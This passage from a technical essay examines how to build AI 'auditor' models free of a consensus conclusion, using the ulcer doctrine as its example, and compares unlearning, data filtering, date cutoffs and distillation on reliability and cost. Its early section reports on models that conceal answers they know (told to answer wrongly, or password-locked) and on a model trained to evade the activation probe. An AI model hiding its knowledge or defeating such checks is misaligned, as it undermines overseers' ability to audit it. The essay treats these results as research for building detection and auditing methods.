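2. Subtract the average activations for the wrong options from those for the correct option, then average this difference over all the questions. The result is a direction that distinguishes answers the model treats as correct.
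3. For a new question, score each option by how far its activations lie in that direction. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises.

If each option has two activations and the direction is (2, −1), an option "acid" at (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and "infection" at (1, 2) scores 0. The model's activations would then represent acid as the answer, even if the model wrote "infection". A direction found with one set of questions also works well on others, so an auditor's developers could find it with uncontroversial questions and then apply it to questions about ulcers.

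The method identified the concealed answer 70–87% of the time across eight models told to give wrong answers, compared with 28–40% for questions the models could not answer. It also identified the answer 93% of the time in a model that answered properly only after a password, and 90% of the time in one with circuit breaking. After unlearning with RMU, the rate dropped from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer.

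The study counts this last result as erasure. But light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned answers, so developers would have to fine-tune a copy of the auditor and repeat the measurement.

The measurement also has to be made before the auditor sees any evidence. Once it has read Dragstedt's experiments, it may recognise "acid" as the answer because it finds them convincing. The percentages are averages over many questions, but a single doctrine provides only one, and asking it in fifty different ways would not produce fifty independent measurements.

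Developers could also defeat the test by training a model against it. In the study, a model deliberately trained this way gave readings as low as those for unknown answers, although it could still answer correctly when given its trigger. An auditor's developers should therefore keep the readings out of training and use them only for checking.

### Surprise before and after a cutoff

For models that exclude knowledge by date, Luo and colleagues measured how much descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 surprised each model:

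surprise = −log₂(probability of the description and year) / length in bytes

Surprise is measured in bits per byte, so a 50-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a surprise of 2. For historical models such as TypewriterLM, surprise was higher for events from shortly before their cutoffs onwards. For a modern model, it stayed nearly flat and fell slightly for recent events. Luo and colleagues conclude that the historical models' knowledge generally stopped at their cutoffs, but that the surprise curve cannot rule out leaks.

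Liu's tests show that such a curve responds to missing sources. The ratio of Lüshi-1840's surprise to a modern model's was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Liu then trained smaller models with and without later court records and other books, which added only 2.7% to the training text. The corresponding figure was 1.33 without them and 1.16 with them, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

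Measured surprise also depends on style. A third model, trained only on text from before 1644, showed 17% more surprise at events after 1840 than the model trained on text up to 1840, although neither model's training data covered those years. Liu attributes this to the third model's unfamiliarity with the official prose of the later dynasty. The surprise curve also failed to reveal the later books left in Lüshi-1840's training data.

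A consensus conclusion such as the ulcer doctrine often has no single date, so even a perfect curve would not show that an auditor is free of it. Developers could compare the probabilities that the auditor and a model never trained on the conclusion assign to "Acid causes ulcers" and "Infection causes ulcers". This would measure how familiar the sentences are, but not how the auditor judges a biopsy report.

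### Planting an invented conclusion

An experiment on judgement needs a conclusion that researchers can completely control. They could invent one about "Orrin wilt", an imaginary disease of barley that might come from a fungus or from a lack of zinc:

1. **Write the literature.** One set of documents contains field trials, soil tests and microscope reports that support both causes equally. A second set contains the consensus that a fungus is to blame, in textbook statements, spraying guides and advertisements for fungicide.
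2. **Train two small models from scratch.** The original model trains on ordinary text and both sets. The never-trained model gets neutral documents of the same length in place of the second set.
3. **Unlearn the consensus.** The researchers apply an unlearning method to a copy of the original model and check that it no longer states the conclusion.
4. **Ask for verdicts.** All three models read new evidence files in which the two causes have equally strong support, and say which cause the evidence favours.

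For half of the models, the planted consensus should be that zinc is the cause, so that any general tendency to suspect fungi cancels out. Each evidence file should also have a mirror version with the two causes swapped. The consensus has to be planted during pretraining, because Deeb and Roger found that some methods easily remove invented facts added by fine-tuning.

Suppose the never-trained model sides with the planted conclusion in 50% of cases and the unlearned model in 62%. If the unlearned model copies the conclusion in a fraction λ of cases and otherwise judges like the never-trained model, then

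0.62 = λ + (1 − λ) × 0.50

λ = (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24

In the earlier example, an independent auditor's agreement had a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A copying share of 0.24 reduces it to (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.9) / (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2), or about 2.4. Agreement would then raise the probability of a conclusion from 0.8 to 0.90 instead of 0.95. If the original model had sided with the conclusion in 80% of cases, its copying share would have been 0.6, so unlearning would have removed 60% of the copying.

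A negative λ indicates overcorrection. If the unlearned model sided with the conclusion in only 42% of cases, λ would be −0.16, and the share of automatic objections would be (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.50, or 0.16. An objection from such an auditor would lower the probability of a conclusion from 0.8 to 0.54, whereas an independent auditor's would lower it to 0.33.

Balanced files alone cannot show whether the model copies the conclusion or weighs all the evidence but gives the conclusion a constant advantage. Both explanations fit a rate of 62% on balanced files, but they predict different results when the evidence is lopsided. The last column of the table adds the same amount to the log odds in every row.

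| Evidence in the file | Never-trained model sides with the conclusion | Unlearned model, if it copies in 24% of cases | Unlearned model, if it gives the conclusion a constant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the other cause | 20% | 39% | 29% |
| Balanced | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Favours the conclusion | 90% | 92% | 94% |

The top row matters most for an audit because it represents a false consensus. If the advantage were constant, the likelihood ratio of agreement would be about 3.2 (94/29), so the estimate of 2.4 would be too pessimistic. Lopsided files also show whether the models can weigh evidence at all, which balanced files can't, because a model that guesses on every file would score 50% on those too.

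### How many cases and how many models?

For a standard test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases, where d is the difference between the two rates and p is their average. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, such as 50% against 60%, takes about 390 cases per model. Detecting 5 points takes about 1,570. With 390 cases, the experiment would detect a 5-point difference less than a third of the time, and that difference corresponds to a copying share of 0.1.

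Even a clear result would leave the copying share uncertain. With 390 cases per model, rates of 50% and 62% are compatible with shares from about 0.12 to 0.36, which correspond to likelihood ratios from about 3.1 down to 1.9.

The cases also have to be independent, and 390 rewordings of one field trial are not. Ye met the same problem with market data, where hundreds of shares react to the same news and successive forecasts overlap. Treating every forecast as independent inflated the test statistic by a median factor of 1.9. Adding cases does not make up for having too few models, because a difference between one unlearned model and one never-trained model may come from chance in training. The researchers should repeat the whole procedure from several random starting points, as Ye did with ten.

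The result would apply to an unlearning method used on small models, and only tentatively to a hospital's auditor. An invented consensus in a few thousand documents is less connected to other knowledge than a doctrine that shaped medicine for decades. A large model may also unlearn differently from a small one. Researchers could repeat the experiment with different model sizes and numbers of consensus documents to see whether λ rises or falls.

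### Disguising the evidence

An easier test doesn't require a model that was never trained on the conclusion. The tester gives the auditor the same evidence twice, once as written and once with the names that identify the topic replaced, so that acid becomes "factor A" and bacteria "factor B". If the verdict changes, the names affected it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used this technique on a model with 20 billion weights. In three historical disputes and two constructed ones, the model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the known facts. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when it saw invented ones, where guessing gives 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the episodes rather than judging them.

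That conclusion is uncertain because it rests on only five episodes. On one of them, Einstein's theory against Lorentz's, the model was right every time even without the names. On the two constructed disputes, which had no historical outcome to remember, real names raised its accuracy from 25% to 83%, so names must also have helped in some way other than by reminding the model of the outcome.

The real names would also help an auditor legitimately. Knowing that acid can damage tissue is relevant to whether it causes ulcers, and replacing "acid" with "factor A" keeps the auditor from using that knowledge as well as the doctrine. A changed verdict is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that the auditor copied the conclusion. An unchanged verdict is not conclusive either, because the auditor may recognise a famous experiment from its numbers.

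### Reaching the conclusion unaided

If an auditor reaches the ulcer doctrine from the evidence without being told it, its agreement supports the doctrine when developers thoroughly excluded the doctrine from its training data, because the auditor has no memory of it to draw on. If they used unlearning instead, the agreement may come from what remains of the doctrine in the weights.

Yang proposes testing whether an unlearned model can re-derive the result it was made to forget. A success would count only if no forgotten material had leaked. To check for leaks, testers would question the model with paraphrases and indirect chains of reasoning, examine its activations and try to recover the result with light fine-tuning. They would also measure the model's unrelated abilities, in case unlearning had damaged them.

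Because of the weaknesses already described, an auditor could pass all these checks and still remember the conclusion. Comparing it with a model never trained on the conclusion would be a firmer test, since any successes beyond that model's rate would probably come from memory.

Whether a model invented a theorem's proof or remembered it matters only to someone measuring the model's ability, because the theorem is true either way once a proof checker accepts the proof. No such checker exists for the case for the ulcer doctrine. Its strength depends on how much weight the auditor gives to Palmer's stain or Dragstedt's acid measurements, and remembering the doctrine could affect that weighting.

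Hassabis's proposed test instead excludes everything after 1911 from the training data. The data would still include some of Einstein's preparation for general relativity, such as his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. That makes the test easier, but it suits an auditor, which should also have the supporting evidence and lack only the conclusion.

The main threat to such a test is later text leaking into the training data. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stage in building a model with 3.29 billion weights, meant to make physics discoveries from text written before 1900. According to the card, the standard base model had trained on some later data, so this version starts from a separate base model without that data. If the standard model proposed one of Einstein's ideas, nobody could be sure that it hadn't read the idea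 during training.

Historical models may also be too weak for their failures to be informative. Luo and colleagues gave several of them difficult school science questions, most of which have four options. A version of GPT-1900 answered 23.9% correctly, about the same as guessing. TypewriterLM reached 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. The modern wording of the questions probably lowered these scores, but a model at this level could fail to reach a conclusion however good the evidence was. The control in which developers also withhold a conclusion that is certainly true would reveal this weakness.

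Objections that a model raises unaided need a similar check, since it may challenge an old consensus because its training data showed that the consensus later fell. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) looked for this by having AI systems write astronomy research questions from the literature up to each of four cutoff years, then checking the questions against later papers. One system's questions anticipated the refutation of an accepted premise in 2 of 50 cases for the 2010 cutoff, when the underlying model's training data certainly covered later developments, and in none of 150 cases for the later cutoffs. This would fit recall, but two cases are too few to tell. Another system's questions anticipated such refutations in every period, including 5 of 50 cases for the period after the model's training data ended, where it could not simply have recalled the outcome.

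## What does each route cost?

Unlearning is far cheaper than exclusion when there are many conclusions to audit, because developers can repeat it on a model they already have. Each new exclusion normally requires training a new model. The filter itself costs little, and removing a single conclusion should barely affect general competence. But a date cutoff early enough to remove an old doctrine leaves a much weaker model.

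### The price of a filter

O'Brien and colleagues counted about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train one model, and applying their full two-step filter to all its data added 0.83%. About two-thirds of the added computation came from running a larger language model to prepare material for the filter.

This count leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs (the chips that train AI models), or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training took 15,632 GPU-hours, so filtering may have taken up to 18% as much machine time as training.

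Never training on a conclusion is expensive mainly because the training has to be repeated for the next conclusion. A $476,000 contract covered all the pretraining runs for this project, and the models were small by current standards. Merchant and Levy consider it prohibitively expensive to retrain a leading model for each date cutoff. They add that there may not be enough older text to train one, because developers collected much of today's training data only recently.

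Developers can get several date cutoffs from one training run if they train on text in chronological order. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights this way on a trillion tokens of web text, saving a copy after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. This method suits only recent conclusions, and the earlier copies have trained on less text.

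Filtering by subject did little harm to general competence. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general tests, and four filtered versions averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. On the broadest of these tests, all four filtered versions scored lower, but by less than two percentage points.

A filter for one conclusion would delete much less. If 100,000 passages of 100 tokens each state the ulcer doctrine, removing them would delete 10 million of the 550 billion training tokens, or about 0.002%.

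### Why early cutoffs cost more

The table shows how several models scored on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The figures come from two studies, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Weights | Date cutoff | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% |
| Kelly and colleagues' model | 4 billion | 2024 | 54.4% |
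| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | None imposed | 77.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | None imposed | 81.8% |

TypewriterLM scored 34 points below a modern model with about half as many weights. But the cutoff date can't be the only reason for such gaps, since the model with a 2024 cutoff did no better than talkie.

The best evidence on talkie is a comparison with talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, but from the modern web. The web model did better on average. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap roughly halved, and the two models performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect the rest of the gap comes from the range of subjects in old texts and from poor scans. In their tests, models trained on old texts read by conventional scanning software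 learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Unfamiliar prose also lowers the scores of historical models. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite test questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, so the gap between them shrank from 30 points to 14.

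The quantity of text may matter more than its date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic judge to compare date-limited models with a modern model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. The judge preferred the 1999-cutoff model 12.6% of the time and the 2024-cutoff model 16.8% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. Twenty-five more years of text therefore raised the rate by only about four percentage points. The date-limited models were also unreliable about events before their cutoffs. When completing a list of presidents, every version from 2015 to 2024 put George W. Bush where Barack Obama belonged.

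Kelly and colleagues say that avoiding later knowledge reduces performance "very little". Their model averaged 58.1% on seven tests, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, but most of this gap must have other causes, because they tested the 2024 copy, whose cutoff had removed almost nothing. Their finance experiment is more informative. They used the models to turn news from 2014 to 2020 into share portfolios, and portfolios built with each previous year's copy performed about as well as those built with the final copy. A recent cutoff may therefore reduce performance only slightly, but the experiment doesn't show how a 1913 cutoff would affect it.

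### Can the auditor still follow the argument?

General tests don't show whether an auditor that doesn't know the ulcer doctrine could understand a paper whose author took it for granted. Such a paper might report stomach acid levels before and after surgery without explaining why the author measured them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could find answers in abstracts, but that task did not require them to supply an unstated premise.

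Sometimes the field's vocabulary contains the conclusion. Doctors call these ulcers "peptic", after pepsin, a digestive enzyme that works in acid, and some use the term "acid-peptic disease". Such terms hint at the doctrine, but if developers remove them, the auditor will struggle with the literature.

Knowing what researchers believed also helps in judging their work. A reader who knows that most doctors blamed acid can suspect that a pathologist dismissed bacteria too quickly. An auditor without that knowledge might accept "contaminated sample" without question. Telling the auditor about the consensus after the first verdict would partly solve this.

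The likelihood ratio from the illustrative calculation at the start can show how much competence is worth giving up for independence. Suppose ignorance makes an auditor guess in a fraction g of cases, agreeing half the time, while a better-informed auditor copies the consensus in a fraction λ. Otherwise, they judge equally well. Their agreement is equally strong evidence when

g = 2λ / (1 + λ)

If the informed auditor copies the consensus conclusion in 25% of cases, the ignorant auditor can guess in up to 40% of cases before its agreement becomes less valuable than the informed auditor's. If unlearning has reduced copying to 10%, the limit on guessing falls to 18%.

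Guessing, unlike copying, also makes an auditor's objections weaker evidence. With the earlier numbers, an objection from the auditor that guesses in 40% of cases lowers the probability of the conclusion from 0.8 to only 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the one that copies. By this measure, an auditor made ignorant by a 1913 cutoff could easily be worse than one that copies.

### Unlearning, then training a fresh model

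Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's probabilities for each next word. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used it to make unlearning last.

Changing a model's answers isn't enough to remove what it has learned. Researchers trained a model on English and Korean, then trained it further to give almost exactly the same predictions as a second model that had never seen Korean. When they taught both models Korean, the first learned it much faster because its weights still held something useful. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the second, learned Korean about as slowly as the second did.

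A never-trained model is usually unavailable, so their practical method, called UNDO, has three steps:

1. **Unlearn.** Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model. The result is the teacher.
2. **Add noise.** Make a copy, shrink all its weights and add random numbers to them. This damaged copy is the student.
3. **Distil.** Train the student on the teacher's predictions until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the training data once.

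The second step follows a simple formula:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.212. A higher α destroys more of what the weights held, but the student then needs more training to recover.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. Developers would need to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the rest of the training relies on the teacher's predictions. Less compute gives less protection. In the language test, about 30% of the retraining compute achieved roughly half the robustness.

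These experiments were small. One used a language model with only 100 million weights, and the other required a model to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. When used to remove hazardous knowledge from a real model with 2 billion weights, UNDO also slowed relearning, but it reduced general knowledge by 4.88% and had no clear advantage over other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

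For an auditor, distillation helps more against the conclusion's return than against its residual influence. The student does not acquire knowledge that never appears in the teacher's outputs, but it does learn the patterns in those outputs. If the unlearned teacher still predicts "contaminated" after a description of curved bacteria, the student will learn to do the same.

Some researchers have proposed other shortcuts. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes an experiment that uses one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models as the teacher for an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, so that a single exclusion run might serve several models. Merchant and Levy describe how to distil their two-helper correction into the large model itself. In both cases, the student already has the unwanted knowledge in its weights, and the Korean experiment suggests that such a student may hide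 that knowledge without losing it.

### Is distillation just another filter?

One critic argues that unlearning followed by distillation is effectively a form of data filtering. An RMU model roughly produces noise when it detects forbidden text and behaves normally otherwise, so training a student on its output is much like using the model as a classifier and deleting whatever it flags. Developers could instead train a classifier on the same few labelled examples and filter the data directly, which weakens the claim that distillation reduces labelling.

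The method's developers reply that a teacher's predictions can reveal a fact even on text that does not contain it. Suppose a filtered document includes the sentence "The main cause of ulcers is infection." Given the words before "infection," an ordinary teacher would still assign "acid" a high probability, and the student would learn the doctrine from a sentence that contradicts it. Filtering the text is therefore not enough, and the teacher also has to unlearn the doctrine.

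This is a good argument against distilling from an ordinary model on filtered text, but it does not show that distillation is better than pretraining on that text. It also exposes a weakness in distillation, because if the teacher's unlearning did not extend to an antacid advertisement, the teacher's predictions on that text may still pass the doctrine to the student.

An experiment with children's stories points to the same problem. After a small model unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, a student trained on its predictions was still vulnerable to relearning. Stories with and without trees have much more in common than Korean and English do, and statements of the ulcer doctrine are similarly mixed with the evidence an auditor needs. The Korean result may therefore overstate how well this method would work for an auditor.

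One practical advantage of distillation is that developers can test and correct the unlearned teacher before paying for the long training run. With filtering, they learn the full effect only after pretraining.

### A budget for ten conclusions

Suppose developers want to audit ten conclusions with a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues', at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. The estimate rests on four further assumptions:

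- One filtering run of 2,880 GPU-hours finds the texts for all ten conclusions, and each pretraining run takes 15,632 GPU-hours.
- The developers already have an ordinary trained model to use for unlearning.
- One attempt at unlearning takes 34 GPU-hours, the time O'Brien and colleagues needed to fine-tune a model on 305 million tokens. Each conclusion takes ten attempts.
- Distillation needs 70% as many training steps as pretraining, and running the teacher makes each step 24% more expensive.

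The last assumption matters because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the cost of the teacher's predictions.

| Route | Ten auditors, each without one conclusion | One auditor without all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | $478,000 | $56,000 |
| Unlearning | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Unlearning, then distillation | $417,000 | $51,000 |

With these assumptions, distillation saves only about a tenth of the cost of exclusion. It makes more sense for developers who were going to distil their model anyway, since they would pay only for the unlearning.

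The low price of unlearning doesn't include the cost of the never-trained models needed to test it. At full size, those models would cost as much as exclusion. Smaller ones are much cheaper, because a model with a tenth of the weights trained on a tenth of the text needs about a hundredth of the computation. Training one original and ten never-trained models of that size, each from five random starting points, would cost about $26,000, more than twice as much as the unlearning.

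For a large model, the difference in cost is big enough to decide between the routes. Ten separate exclusions would take ten training runs and cost $300 million, at $30 million per run, the upper estimate for the proposed model without the idea of consciousness. Correcting the output with two small helper models avoids retraining but makes the model more expensive to use. By Merchant and Levy's formula, two helpers with 4 billion weights each add about 30% to the cost of every word a model with 27 billion weights produces.

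These figures leave out the cost of paying experts to decide which sentences state a conclusion and which report evidence. All three routes need that work for every conclusion, and for a small model it could cost more than the computing.

### Ten conclusions missing from one model

Excluding all ten conclusions at once, which the right-hand column of the table makes attractive, risks depriving the auditor of background it needs. Most accepted conclusions are probably true, and at the earlier prior of 0.8, about eight of the ten would be. The loss of text is a smaller concern, because the filter would remove only about 0.02% of it even if each conclusion appears in 100,000 short passages.

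If the conclusions come from unrelated fields, this should matter little. An auditor can judge the ulcer doctrine without knowing what economists think about tariffs. But if the list also includes the belief that bacteria cannot live in the stomach, which supported the ulcer doctrine, an auditor without that belief would examine the bacterial evidence more freely. If the list instead includes the sound conclusion that some bacteria cause lasting inflammation, removing it would make the infection theory look less plausible than it should. Developers would have to check every pair of conclusions for such connections, which means 45 pairs for ten conclusions.

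The prompt can restore much of the missing background. For the ulcer audit, it could include any of the other nine conclusions that the model needs, with the evidence for each. It would have to leave out any that reveal the answer, such as a conclusion that antacids are the best treatment for ulcers. The next audit would then start in a new session.

Unlearning ten conclusions from one model is riskier because the damage can add up, as it did when Wang and colleagues enlarged their forget set of Harry Potter facts. Developers can avoid this by unlearning each conclusion from a fresh copy of the original model, which doesn't increase the budget above. They can also unlearn a conclusion that nobody thought to question when the model was trained, whereas excluding it would require another pretraining run.
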